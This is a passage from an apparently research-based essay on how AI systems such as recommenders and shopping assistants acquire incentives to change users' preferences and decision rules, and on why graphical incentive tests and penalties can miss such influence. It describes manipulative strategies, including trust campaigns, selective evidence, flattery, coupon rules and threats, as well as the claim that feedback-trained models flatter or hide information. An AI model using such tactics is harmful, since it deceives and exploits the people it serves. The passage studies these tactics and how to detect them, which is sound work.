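*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a penalty on the preference shifts themselves. According to Carey, the paper infers preferences, which are not directly observable, from gradual changes in users' behaviour over long sequences of interaction. The experiment compared recommenders with and without the penalty, and scored their recommendations by three sets of preferences: users' preferences at each moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if they had seen random recommendations instead.

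The table shows the recommenders' scores under the simulated users' true preferences. The "oracle" recommenders were trained on the true user model, and the others in a simulation.

| Preferences used for scoring | Oracle, no penalty | Oracle, penalty | Simulation, no penalty | Simulation, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
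| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the oracle recommender changed users' preferences, and its recommendations scored well on the changed preferences but slightly below zero on the initial ones. The penalty lowered the score on current preferences by about 2 points and raised the score on initial preferences by about 6. It worked nearly as well for recommenders trained in the simulation, which matters because no company has access to its users' true preferences.

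Both penalized recommenders also had higher total scores than the unpenalized ones when the evaluation used estimated preferences, but the estimates understated the damage. The unpenalized oracle recommender scored an estimated 2.05 on the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, when its true score was −1.09. A company that relied on such estimates might therefore underestimate how much its system was changing people. The comparison also somewhat favours the penalty, since two of the three scores use preferences that the unpenalized recommenders were not optimized to satisfy.

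### Preferences as part of the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the whole problem into a general model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary state s a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. The transition function becomes

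T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change the person as well as her surroundings. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. This is the variable model in its most general form. The shopper's trust is part of θ, and the campaign gives θ a new value while T stays the same.

In this model, an agent influences a person if the probabilities for the course of θ differ from those under a policy of inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so it is closer to Carey's impact incentive than to an instrumental control incentive.

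Adding θ to the state doesn't determine which θ should be used to evaluate the outcome. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. At first he dislikes them and would score being shown them at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. Bob would never want the theories by his original preferences but would always want them by his later ones, so no policy is best by both standards.

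Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | The agent may stop her from changing her mind |
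| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | The agent gets no credit for helping her to better ones, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current preferences, whose natural course the agent may not alter | Inaction is often the only policy left |
| Myopic reward | Her current preferences, one step at a time | The agent ignores later harm and is less capable |
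| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Inaction is often the only policy that qualifies |

Recommenders that learn to maximize clicks over time optimize something close to real-time reward. Final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could explain why such models flatter people or hide information from them, since an answer scores well if it has persuaded the reader by the time she rates it. Under final reward, even a system that took only one step would convert Bob.

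Initial reward can still give an agent a motive to influence people, even though it scores the agent by preferences recorded at the start, which the agent cannot change. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. The system may also push a person away from the preferences it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, and then to remain one while he is miserable. Natural shifts reward has the same problem here, since he would have kept his ambition without the system.

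Shortening the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, is an unreliable remedy. Suppose the trust campaign lowers the shopping assistant's reward by 1 point at first and then raises it by 0.16 points per visit. The gains first exceed the loss on the seventh visit, so an assistant with a horizon of six visits wouldn't run the campaign. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where influence is permanent, a real-time objective with a long enough horizon will favour changing a person's preferences if the changed preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run. But a short horizon can create other incentives. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's confidence later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

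ParetoUD is their own proposal. The agent may influence a person, but only if every set of preferences she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other policy improves on for some preferences without being worse for others. For the shopper, keep the earlier values of 1 for a good product and −1 for a bad one, but suppose that once she trusts the brand she values both at 1. Consider also a short lesson that only stops her buying after bad reviews, so that her rule becomes (0.9, 0). The average values per visit are:

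| Act | Judged while she distrusts the brand | Judged once she trusts it |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trust campaign | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Short lesson | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Real-time and final reward favour the campaign, because it makes her a shopper who gets 0.90 per visit by her own standards. Initial reward rejects the campaign and accepts the lesson. ParetoUD rejects both, the lesson because it is worse than no influence by the standards of a trusting shopper. She would hold those standards only if the assistant had run its campaign, yet the rule counts them against a lesson that prevents purchases she would regret. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is often too cautious, and propose that where it permits nothing, the designer should reconsider whether to build the system.

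Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy can settle such cases, but they note that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one. Their analysis assumes that the designer already knows θ and how it changes. In practice she would have to learn both, and decide which facts about a person belong to θ and which to the world around her. Even then, she could not tell from the mathematics whether a given influence was welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can reverse their judgement of an influence when the same numbers are given a different story. For example, Bob's numbers would also fit a boy who hates mathematics until a tutor gets him interested.

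## Influence that passes from one mechanism to another

The test for an instrumental control incentive is whether a path runs from the agent's decision through a variable to the agent's utility. The test uses only object-level variables, so it can miss a connection between mechanisms. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues found this problem in a recommender that Everitt and other colleagues had proposed as a safe design. The recommender's diagram shows no incentive to influence the user's opinion, yet the recommender's policy can depend on how easily opinions change.

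### The recommender with a fixed user model

The recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks rather than real ones. Its diagram has five variables: the user's original opinion, a model of that opinion, the posts, the user's opinion after seeing the posts, and the predicted clicks. The recommender sees the model and chooses the posts, and the model and the posts determine the predicted clicks. The posts also affect the user's later opinion, but no arrow leaves that opinion, so it cannot lie on a path to the reward. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the recommender had no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinion.

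Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the five variables and ask which mechanisms respond to changes in the others. An arrow runs from the predicted-click function to the recommender's policy because training rewards the recommender for predicted clicks, so training with a different function would produce a different policy.

Another arrow may run into the predicted-click function from the mechanism that determines how posts change a person's opinion. This arrow exists if the company fit the function to records of what past users clicked on, as companies commonly do. Those users' opinions changed as they read, which affected what they clicked on. If people reacted to posts differently, the records would be different, and so would the function. The two arrows form a path from people's reactions, through the predicted-click function, to the recommender's policy.

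The earlier example of cat and panda posts puts numbers on this path. A user who clicks on one panda post grows so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the rest. The table shows the predictions for five posts of one kind, and what the recommender would do, under two ways of obtaining the function. (The application to this recommender is illustrative, and so are the shopper's figures below.)

| How the company fits the function | If panda posts make users fond of pandas | If panda posts don't change anyone's taste |
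|---|---|---|
| To records of whole sessions | Pandas 2, cats 0.97: shows pandas | Pandas 0.66, cats 0.97: shows cats |
| To clicks on posts shown singly | Pandas 0.66, cats 0.97: shows cats | Pandas 0.66, cats 0.97: shows cats |

In the first row, the recommender shows pandas only because panda posts change people. The object-level diagram is still correct, though incomplete. If panda posts did not change one particular user, the function would still predict two clicks for her, and the recommender would get the same reward. The recommender therefore gains nothing from changing her opinion in particular.

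Kenton and colleagues nevertheless say that the recommender can be seen as influencing people in a goal-directed way, meaning that its behaviour adapts to changes in how the influence works. An influence is incidental if the system would behave the same way if the influence stopped. The influence of the recommender in the first row is not incidental, because the recommender would switch to cats if the influence stopped.

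The recommender wouldn't switch by itself. If users stopped being susceptible to pandas tomorrow, it would go on showing pandas until the company fitted a new function and retrained the recommender. Kenton and colleagues accept that, on their definition, a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but they count the training process that produced it as one. The goal-directed influence therefore belongs to the whole arrangement of records, fitting and training, and inspecting the finished recommender alone might not reveal it.

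Everitt and colleagues probably had the second row in mind, since they suggested training the function on posts offered individually. A function trained this way has no incoming arrow from people's reactions, so their conclusion holds. Kenton and colleagues grant this but point out that the same object-level diagram fits both rows. The company could approximate the second row by using only the first post each new user sees, but it would have to discard most of its records.

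Refitting the function every month with the latest clicks would introduce a further problem, because this month's posts would affect users' opinions, which would affect their clicks and so next month's rewards. In a diagram that covers both months, this is an ordinary path between object-level variables, and the ordinary test would find it.

### When to trust the graphical test

A diagram alone cannot show whether a system is safe if two readings of it support opposite conclusions. Kenton and colleagues say this casts doubt on several applications of the method, including path-specific objectives. They conclude that designers can trust the graphical test only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. The recommender in the first row violates this condition because its predicted-click function has incoming arrows but is not a decision rule.

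The condition reflects what an influence diagram can record. Kenton and colleagues give one procedure for converting a mechanised graph into an influence diagram and another for converting it back. The second procedure works out which mechanisms matter to each decision-maker and draws arrows from those mechanisms into the decision rules. It never draws arrows into other mechanisms, so any such arrows in the original graph are lost in the round trip. Kenton and colleagues prove that the round trip restores the original graph when, among other assumptions, every mechanism with an incoming arrow belongs to a decision.

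Many physical systems satisfy the condition. The usual example is air temperature, which depends on altitude. Some countries are higher than others, but the law that relates altitude to temperature doesn't change with the terrain. Kenton and colleagues expect exceptions in sociological data and in data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. By the same reasoning, a reward function fitted to human ratings is an exception. If the raters were harder to flatter, the fitted function would reward flattery less, and the trained system would flatter people less.

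Hammond and colleagues allow arrows only into decision rules, so in their graphs the predicted-click function cannot have an incoming arrow. A designer could avoid this restriction by treating the function as something another agent chooses in order to make accurate predictions. But then the diagram has two agents, and the incentive test applies to only one.

Kenton and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, estimates the reward from each action, and another part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a shopping assistant's critic estimates 0.90 sales per visit if the assistant runs the trust campaign and 0.74 if it doesn't. The actor then runs the campaign. The critic is scored only on accuracy and the actor only on choosing the action with the highest estimate, so neither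 is scored on changing the shopper.

Christiano pointed out in 2019 that drawing the critic as the only agent looks reasonable but leads the test to detect no incentive to influence either the state or the reward. Yet if campaigns stopped working, the critic would lower its estimate and the actor would stop running them. The mechanised graph has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's. A coarser diagram that treats the whole program as one agent shows the path from action to state to reward, so the test detects the incentive. Kenton and colleagues say a useful test for several agents would have to capture the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly.

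### A rule that rewards compliance

An agent can also influence someone through its decision rule even when its individual actions don't benefit it. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's utility but not its own, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. Although the first agent's choice cannot help it, its decision rule can, because the second agent adapts to that rule.

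Suppose an assistant recommends whatever a brand is promoting that week and earns a commission if the shopper buys it. Its only decision is whether to give her a coupon, at the brand's expense, after she buys or declines. This week's product has bad reviews and is worth −1 to her, while a coupon is worth 1.5. If she knows the assistant gives coupons only to shoppers who follow its recommendations, buying is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and declining is worth 0, so she buys. If she knows it gives everybody a coupon, buying is still worth 0.5 but declining is worth 1.5, so she declines.

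The assistant gives her the coupon after she has made her choice. No path runs from the coupon to that week's commission, so under the ordinary test the assistant has no incentive to influence her, even though its decision rule has changed hers.

Kenton and colleagues exclude such strategies by assuming that every agent plays a best response to the others' rules and breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. If we hold the shopper's rule fixed, the assistant earns the same commission whatever it does with the coupons, so every coupon rule ties. Even if the fixed order put rewarding compliance first, the assistant would follow that rule however the shopper responded to it. If each coupon cost the assistant even a small amount, its best response would be to give none.

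Under these assumptions, Kenton and colleagues' agent-finding procedure labels the first agent's choice and utility as chance nodes. They believe that the mechanised graph is still accurate and that the error arises when the procedure turns that graph into an influence diagram. They leave open which agents learn to exploit the influence of their own rules.

A system can probably learn to influence people through its rule only if its score covers enough time for them to notice the rule and respond. A program that credits each coupon with only that week's commission would score no higher for rewarding compliance. One that maximizes a year's commission could learn that shoppers who receive coupons for following recommendations follow more of them. Selecting among whole policies could have the same effect. In the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues adapted, copies of the best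 networks regularly replaced the worst, so a policy's lasting effects on users could help it survive.

Researchers also study how to design such policies deliberately. In a reverse Stackelberg game, a leader announces how it will respond to whatever the other side does, instead of announcing a single action. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) considers a leader who doesn't know the other agents' preferences. The leader's policy has to draw out responses that reveal those preferences while steering the agents towards a socially optimal result. This requires the kind of influence that Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude.

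A side-effect penalty could also miss the coupon rule. The shopper used to decline every badly reviewed product and now buys them all, so a penalty that compared her decision rule with and without the assistant's policy would be 1, the maximum. But a stepwise penalty compares giving one coupon with doing nothing on that occasion. If she already knows the policy, withholding a single coupon after she has bought leaves her rule unchanged, so the stepwise penalty is 0. The designer has to compare whole policies to detect this influence.

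### Commitment

The coupon rule works because the shopper expects the assistant to follow it. Mishra and colleagues analyse this kind of advantage as commitment. The leader commits to a decision rule before the game begins, which they represent as an intervention that fixes the leader's rule. The follower then picks her best response. Their example has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
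|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one more point from T than from B. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, which gives the leader 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower does better with R, and the leader gets 3.

The leader can do even better by committing to a random choice. If it plays T with probability at most 2/3, R is at least as good for the follower as L. Mishra and colleagues calculate the leader's payoffs, and the follower's payoffs below can be derived from the same figures.

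| Leader's commitment | Follower's response | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | R | 3 | 2 |
| T half the time | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T two times in three | R, by a tie-break | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Always B, in secret | L | 1 | 0 |

(For a secret commitment to B, Mishra and colleagues' text gives the leader 2, but their payoffs give 1.)

Both players gain if the leader commits to B, so influence through a rule can benefit the person influenced. But the leader's most profitable commitment leaves the follower worse off than she would be with no commitment. The follower responds with R to both commitments, so a penalty that depends only on how far her decision rule has moved would be the same for both.

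Commitment also requires the leader to give up its best response. Once the follower has chosen R, the leader would get 4 by switching to T, so she needs a reason to believe it won't. A person might need a contract or a reputation to convince her. It may be easier for her to believe this of a deployed program, because it follows the same rule until somebody updates it, and its users can watch what it does for weeks.

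### When the person is a second decision-maker

The instrumental control incentive test checks whether a variable makes a difference under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues define it only for diagrams with a single decision, where the mechanisms in the rest of the system are fixed and optimal policies are well defined. If the person also makes decisions, the agent's best decision rule depends on the person's rule, and there may be several equilibria.

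In the job market that Hammond and colleagues describe, for example, the hiring system might hire everybody, with or without a degree. The worker's education then has no effect on whether she gets the job, so she has no incentive to influence the hiring decision. In another equilibrium, with the same diagram and payoffs, the system hires only graduates, and she does have that incentive.

Drawing a person as a decision-maker also makes the arrows into her choice harder to interpret. Vonk and colleagues turn a deterrence problem into a game by making the adversary's choice to attack or refrain the decision of a second agent. The adversary sees whether the deterring side's message is explicit or vague. The arrow from the message to the adversary's choice shows that this information is available, but the adversary may ignore it, so the designer can't tell from the arrow whether the message has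 any effect.

Everitt and colleagues mention earlier methods that reduce several decisions to one by assigning policies to the later ones. But if the designer assigns a policy to the shopper, her purchase becomes a chance node again, and its rule doesn't depend on the assistant's. In the coupon example, the designer could instead treat the choice of coupon policy as the assistant's one decision and the shopper's rule as an ordinary variable that depends on it. A path then runs from the policy through her rule and her purchase to the commission, so the test finds the incentive. This works because the assistant fixes its policy first and the shopper responds to it; if each adapted to the other, the diagram would contain a loop.

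Hammond and colleagues use a different reduction to analyse an assistance game, in which a robot and a human share a goal but only the human knows exactly what it is, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. They assume that both have taken their first actions and that the human has taken her second, which leaves only the robot's second action to choose. The single-decision test then shows that the robot can have incentives to respond to the human's preferences and to control the next state. Both incentives are desirable, but by this point the human has no decisions left for the robot to influence.

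Kenton and colleagues' procedure also has trouble with shared goals. In the assistance game, it attributes all the decisions to one agent, so the human no longer appears as a separate party.

Hammond and colleagues define blame and intention for games with several agents. Under their definition, an agent intends the outcomes that it would have to be guaranteed before some other action became at least as good for it. In their example, one robot's patrol obstructs another robot. The patrolling robot cares only about its own payoff and would have no reason to patrol if that payoff were guaranteed, so it doesn't intend the obstruction. But the definition holds everybody's decision rules fixed. Under it, the assistant would not count as intending to influence the shopper with a single coupon, because it earns the same commission with or without the coupon.

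There still seems to be no general incentive test for several agents. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the graphical analysis of what an agent gains from information to problems with several decisions, but left instrumental control incentives and multi-agent diagrams to future work. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) remark that there has been little research on causality in strategic settings with several agents. They build game models from causal models to study the effects of agents' strategic decisions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to install incentives in personal AI agents, still cites the 2021 criteria for analysing the incentives a system already has.

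*MONA* (2025) applies the single-decision test to each action of an agent that optimizes only its immediate reward, part of which is an overseer's approval. Its main theorem states that such an agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has control incentives on both. Because the proof relies on paths from individual actions, it would not cover an overseer who learned the agent's general policy and changed what she approved of as a result.

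Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised graphs might support a more general test. An obvious one would be to check for a path from an agent's decision rule, through another person's rule, to the agent's utility. This would flag the coupon policy, but also many harmless ones. For example, if a shopper knows that an assistant makes honest recommendations, she has good reason to follow its advice, and the assistant earns more commission when she does.

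## Which changes of a decision rule are manipulation

When an assistant changes how a shopper decides, the size of the change doesn't show whether the assistant has wronged her. Suppose the shop starts offering free returns and the assistant tells her. She now has good reason to take a chance on a badly reviewed kettle, because she can send it back. The trust campaign also makes her buy badly reviewed products, and it may leave her with exactly the same decision rule. A designer who wants to penalize the campaign but not the news about returns has to know what makes an influence manipulative.

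### From manipulation to mechanisms

The case for a mechanism penalty rests on a short argument:

1. Manipulation bypasses or corrupts the way a person decides.
2. The way a person decides is her decision rule.
3. Manipulation therefore changes her decision rule, and a mechanism penalty will detect it.

Many definitions support the first step. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) quotes the philosopher Joseph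 Raz's claim that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", which, taken literally, describes a mechanism change.

But the third step doesn't follow from the first two, because an influence can bypass or exploit a person's way of deciding without changing it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who wants a 90-year-old patient to refuse an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, when he could have said just as truthfully that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky. She was already prone to respond differently to the two wordings. In a causal graph, the wording is an input to her decision rule, and the doctor has chosen the input that produces the answer he wants. A mechanism penalty would be zero, since her rule is the same before and after the conversation.

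### Manipulation by good reasons

Gorin also rejects the first step. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he works to win the friend's trust by giving sensible advice, making sound arguments and saying only true things. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin argues that the man was manipulating his friend all along, although the friend had good reasons for everything he came to believe. In another case, a candidate cares only about reducing greenhouse gas emissions, a goal most of her voters oppose. She wins office by arguing persuasively for policies she chose only because they were popular. Gorin stipulates that these policies are also the right ones, so the voters who support them have good reasons too.

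Readers may disagree about the first case, since the lie never comes and the friend only gains from the advice. But if Gorin is right, comparing the friend before and after could not reveal the manipulation, because an honest adviser who gave the same advice would have changed him in the same way. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an AI agent nudges a person to stand up either because her vital signs suggest a health risk or mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements. Her habits might change equally in both cases, but the second nudge may be exploitative.

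Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for the first step. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that counterexamples seriously undermine accounts based on bypassing rationality, hidden influence or the subversion of autonomy, and it also rejects the influential view that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views that treat manipulation as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, which need not trick anyone. Noggle (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Renzo (2025) defines it as intentional interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, but what this covers depends on which kinds of reasons count.

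Cohen (2025) argues that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. He describes features that make an influence more or less manipulative, rather than defining manipulation strictly. These include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects that the person doesn't want, but a lasting change in how she decides is not one of them.

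### Choice, rule and relation

The second step equates the way a person decides with her decision rule, which gives the probability of each choice given anything she might observe. But she arrives at that rule by a principle, her rationality relation. Hammond and colleagues say that these relations fully characterize the process that generates decision rules, so the relation seems a better match for "the way a person decides" than the rule does.

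Suppose a product is worth 1 to the shopper if it turns out to be good and −1 if it turns out to be bad. Nine in ten well-reviewed products are good, and so are three in ten badly reviewed ones. Buying is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average after a good review and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 after a bad one, while declining is worth 0. If she takes the better option nine times in ten, her rule is (0.9, 0.1), as before the campaign. (These figures, and all the calculations from them below, are illustrative.)

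Free returns reduce the loss from a bad product to the trouble of sending it back, say 0.1. Buying after a bad review is now worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23, which makes it the better option, and her rule changes to (0.9, 0.9). She still takes the better option nine times in ten, so her relation is unchanged.

The trust campaign also produces the rule (0.9, 0.9), so the mechanism penalty is 0.8 in both cases. But without free returns, buying after a bad review is still worth −0.4. The campaign may have convinced her that the brand's bad reviews are fake, in which case she still takes what she believes to be the better option, and only her belief is wrong. Or it may have changed her relation by attaching her to the brand so strongly that she no longer considers whether a product is worth buying. A researcher could tell which happened by giving her proof that the reviews are genuine. Her rule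 should return to (0.9, 0.1) if the campaign only misinformed her, but the proof would make little difference if it changed her relation.

A designer might therefore penalize changes in the relation but not changes in the rule. This would not penalize the news about free returns, but it would not penalize a campaign that worked through a false belief either. And it would penalize the lesson in reading reviews, even though that lesson improves the shopper's relation. After the lesson her rule is (1.0, 0.0), so she takes the better option every time.

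### The test of true facts

Another approach is to ask whether the shopper would keep her new rule if she knew the true facts. This is a working test, not an established definition of manipulation. Let V(π; F, u) be the average value of following rule π when the facts are F and u says how much each outcome is worth to her. The new rule π′ passes if

V(π′; F, u₀) ≥ V(π; F, u₀),

where π is her old rule, F the facts as they really are, and u₀ the values she held before the influence. For the campaign, the old rule is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.57 per visit. The new one is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (−0.4) = 0.50, so it fails.

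| Influence | Value of the old rule | Value of the new rule | Would she keep the new rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True news of free returns | 0.65 | 0.68 | Yes |
| False promise of free returns | 0.57 | 0.50 | No |
| Trust campaign | 0.57 | 0.50 | No |
| Lesson in reading reviews | 0.57 | 0.64 | Yes |

The test gives the expected answer in all four cases, including the two that a penalty on the relation got wrong. Its answer is the same whether the campaign worked through a false belief or blind loyalty, because the test compares only how well the two rules would serve her.

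The test's meaning is less clear for people who reason imperfectly. Gorin's patient might refuse the treatment on hearing that 10% of patients die and accept it on hearing that 90% survive. Both statements are true, and even if the doctor gives her both, one has to come first, so there may be no single answer to what she would do if she knew the facts. The formula avoids this difficulty by calculating which rule serves her values best, but then the designer is deciding for her. Hammond and colleagues point out that rationality relations can represent bounded reasoning, but the designer still has to choose which relation to use.

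A harmless or even beneficial trick can also pass the test. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the shopper that sellers keep a list of careless customers and charge them more. She starts reading reviews carefully, and her rule becomes (1.0, 0.0). If she found out, she would probably keep the rule, since it is worth 0.64 to her, but she might still resent the lie. The test ignores the lie because it compares only her rules before and after the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a friend into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would accept what he did but think he should have found another way if he could.

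The choice of u₀ is also a problem because people's values can change for good reasons. The test would count the hours the boy spends on mathematics as a loss if his tutor got him interested in it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that a person can meaningfully consent to such influence, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. They suggest that platforms could ask users beforehand how they would like to spend their time, and afterwards whether they approve of a change. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence if the influence has also changed the standards by which the user judges it; the loyal shopper, for example, might say she was glad of the campaign.

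Finally, a designer can model the relation as a variable. The graphs that Mishra and colleagues use have a node for each decision rule but none for the relation that governs it. The designer could add a node for the relation, with the possible values "takes the better option nine times in ten", "always takes it" and "buys the brand regardless". A fixed function would then produce the shopper's rule from this node's value and the facts. In the new graph, the campaign changes the value of a variable and leaves every mechanism unchanged. Whether the campaign counts as changing her relation or changing a variable therefore depends on the model, as it did for her decision rule. The test of true facts is less exposed to this problem, because both graphs predict the same purchases and so assign the same value to each rule.

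### A lie, a lesson and a threat

Some influences are wrong even though they leave the decision rule unchanged, and others change it with the person's approval. When an influence changes only a choice, the test has to be whether the person would make the same choice if they knew the facts.

| Influence | Decision rule | Rationality relation | Would she stand by the result if she knew the facts? |
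|---|---|---|---|
| Faked good review | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
| False promise of free returns | Changed | Unchanged | No |
| True but selective evidence | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
| Teaching | Changed | Improved | Yes |
| Flattery | Changed, perhaps briefly | May change | Depends on what she values |
| Habit formation | Changed | May stop adapting | Depends on the habit |
| Threat | Changed | Unchanged | Yes, while the threat lasts |

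A lie can change either the inputs to a person's decision rule or the rule itself. A faked review gives a shopper a false input but leaves the rule unchanged, whereas a false promise about returns changes how the shopper responds to every later review.

Selective evidence contains no false statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes. Suppose a kettle has ten reviews, only one of them good, and the assistant shows the shopper that one. She buys with probability 0.9 after seeing a good review and 0.1 after seeing a bad one. If the assistant had picked a review at random, she would have bought with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she learned how the assistant chose the review, she would probably trust its selections less in future. The assistant benefits only as long as her decision rule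 stays the same, so a penalty on changing the rule would, if anything, discourage it from telling her how it chose.

Flattery is harder to classify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that emotional framing can influence judgement through cues unrelated to an argument's merits. If an assistant compliments the shopper's taste and she buys a bad kettle out of goodwill, she would probably regret it. But she might enjoy the compliments, and be willing to spend a little more for them, even if she knew that the assistant gave them to everyone. Cohen counts many ordinary kindnesses as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad.

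Whether a habit is harmful may become clear only when circumstances change. Suppose the assistant gets the shopper into the habit of reordering the same coffee every month without reading reviews. While the coffee is good, this saves her time and the new rule passes the test. If the manufacturer switches to cheaper beans, a shopper who still read reviews would stop buying the coffee, but she keeps buying it. In a mechanised graph, the habit has removed the arrow from the quality of the coffee to her decision rule. The designer should therefore apply the test to plausible future conditions as well as present ones. An addicted shopper may know all the facts and want to stop but be unable to. The designer then has to test against the rule she would choose to have, because her behaviour would give the wrong answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot make a user addicted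 in a single step, so it can plan to do so only if its objective covers many steps.

A threat passes the test and is still wrong. Suppose the assistant will cancel a warranty worth 1 to the shopper whenever she declines a product. After a bad review, buying is worth −0.4 and declining is worth −1, so her rule becomes (0.9, 0.9). Under the threat, the new rule is worth 0.40 per visit and the old one 0.31, so she has good reason to keep the new one. But she was getting 0.57 per visit before the threat. Carroll and colleagues explain that coercion takes away options without damaging a person's ability to choose among those that remain. To detect it, the designer has to compare the shopper's situation with and without the threat, because comparing the two rules under the threat shows only that the new one is better for her.

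### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increased its reward in training. To tell whether it did, the designer needs to know how the system was trained and on what data. A language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text that contains it, even if nobody rewarded the model for its effect on readers. Carroll and colleagues consider incentives neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system might fail to act on an incentive because it had too little training, and a randomly initialized system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

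If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a recommender that tries a harmful post once at random may count as a manipulator. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. Intent concerns the recommender rather than the person's decision rule, which may change by the same amount whether the recommender planned the post or picked it at random.

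Covertness depends on what the person knows. On Carroll and colleagues' account, someone who is aware of an influence and assents to it has been persuaded, someone who is aware of it but doesn't assent has been coerced, and someone who is unaware of it has been manipulated. A shopping assistant that openly offered to break a shopper's habit of reading reviews for hours, and did so with her agreement, would therefore not be manipulating her, even though her decision rule would change as much as if the assistant had acted in secret. But the account also doesn't count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, because people usually notice them. Unawareness is also difficult to measure, because asking users whether a system has changed them may prompt them to say yes.

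A trained system can use covert methods without seeking them out. If its designers reward it only for clicks, nothing penalizes it for appealing to a user's biases when that is the easiest way to get clicks.

To assess harm, the designer needs a baseline and a standard of value. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. To apply this to the shopper, the designer must decide what she would have done without the assistant and whose values determine whether she is better off. Some researchers avoid these questions by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program for ordering mathematics exercises is meant to influence what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't.

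### A boundary around the person

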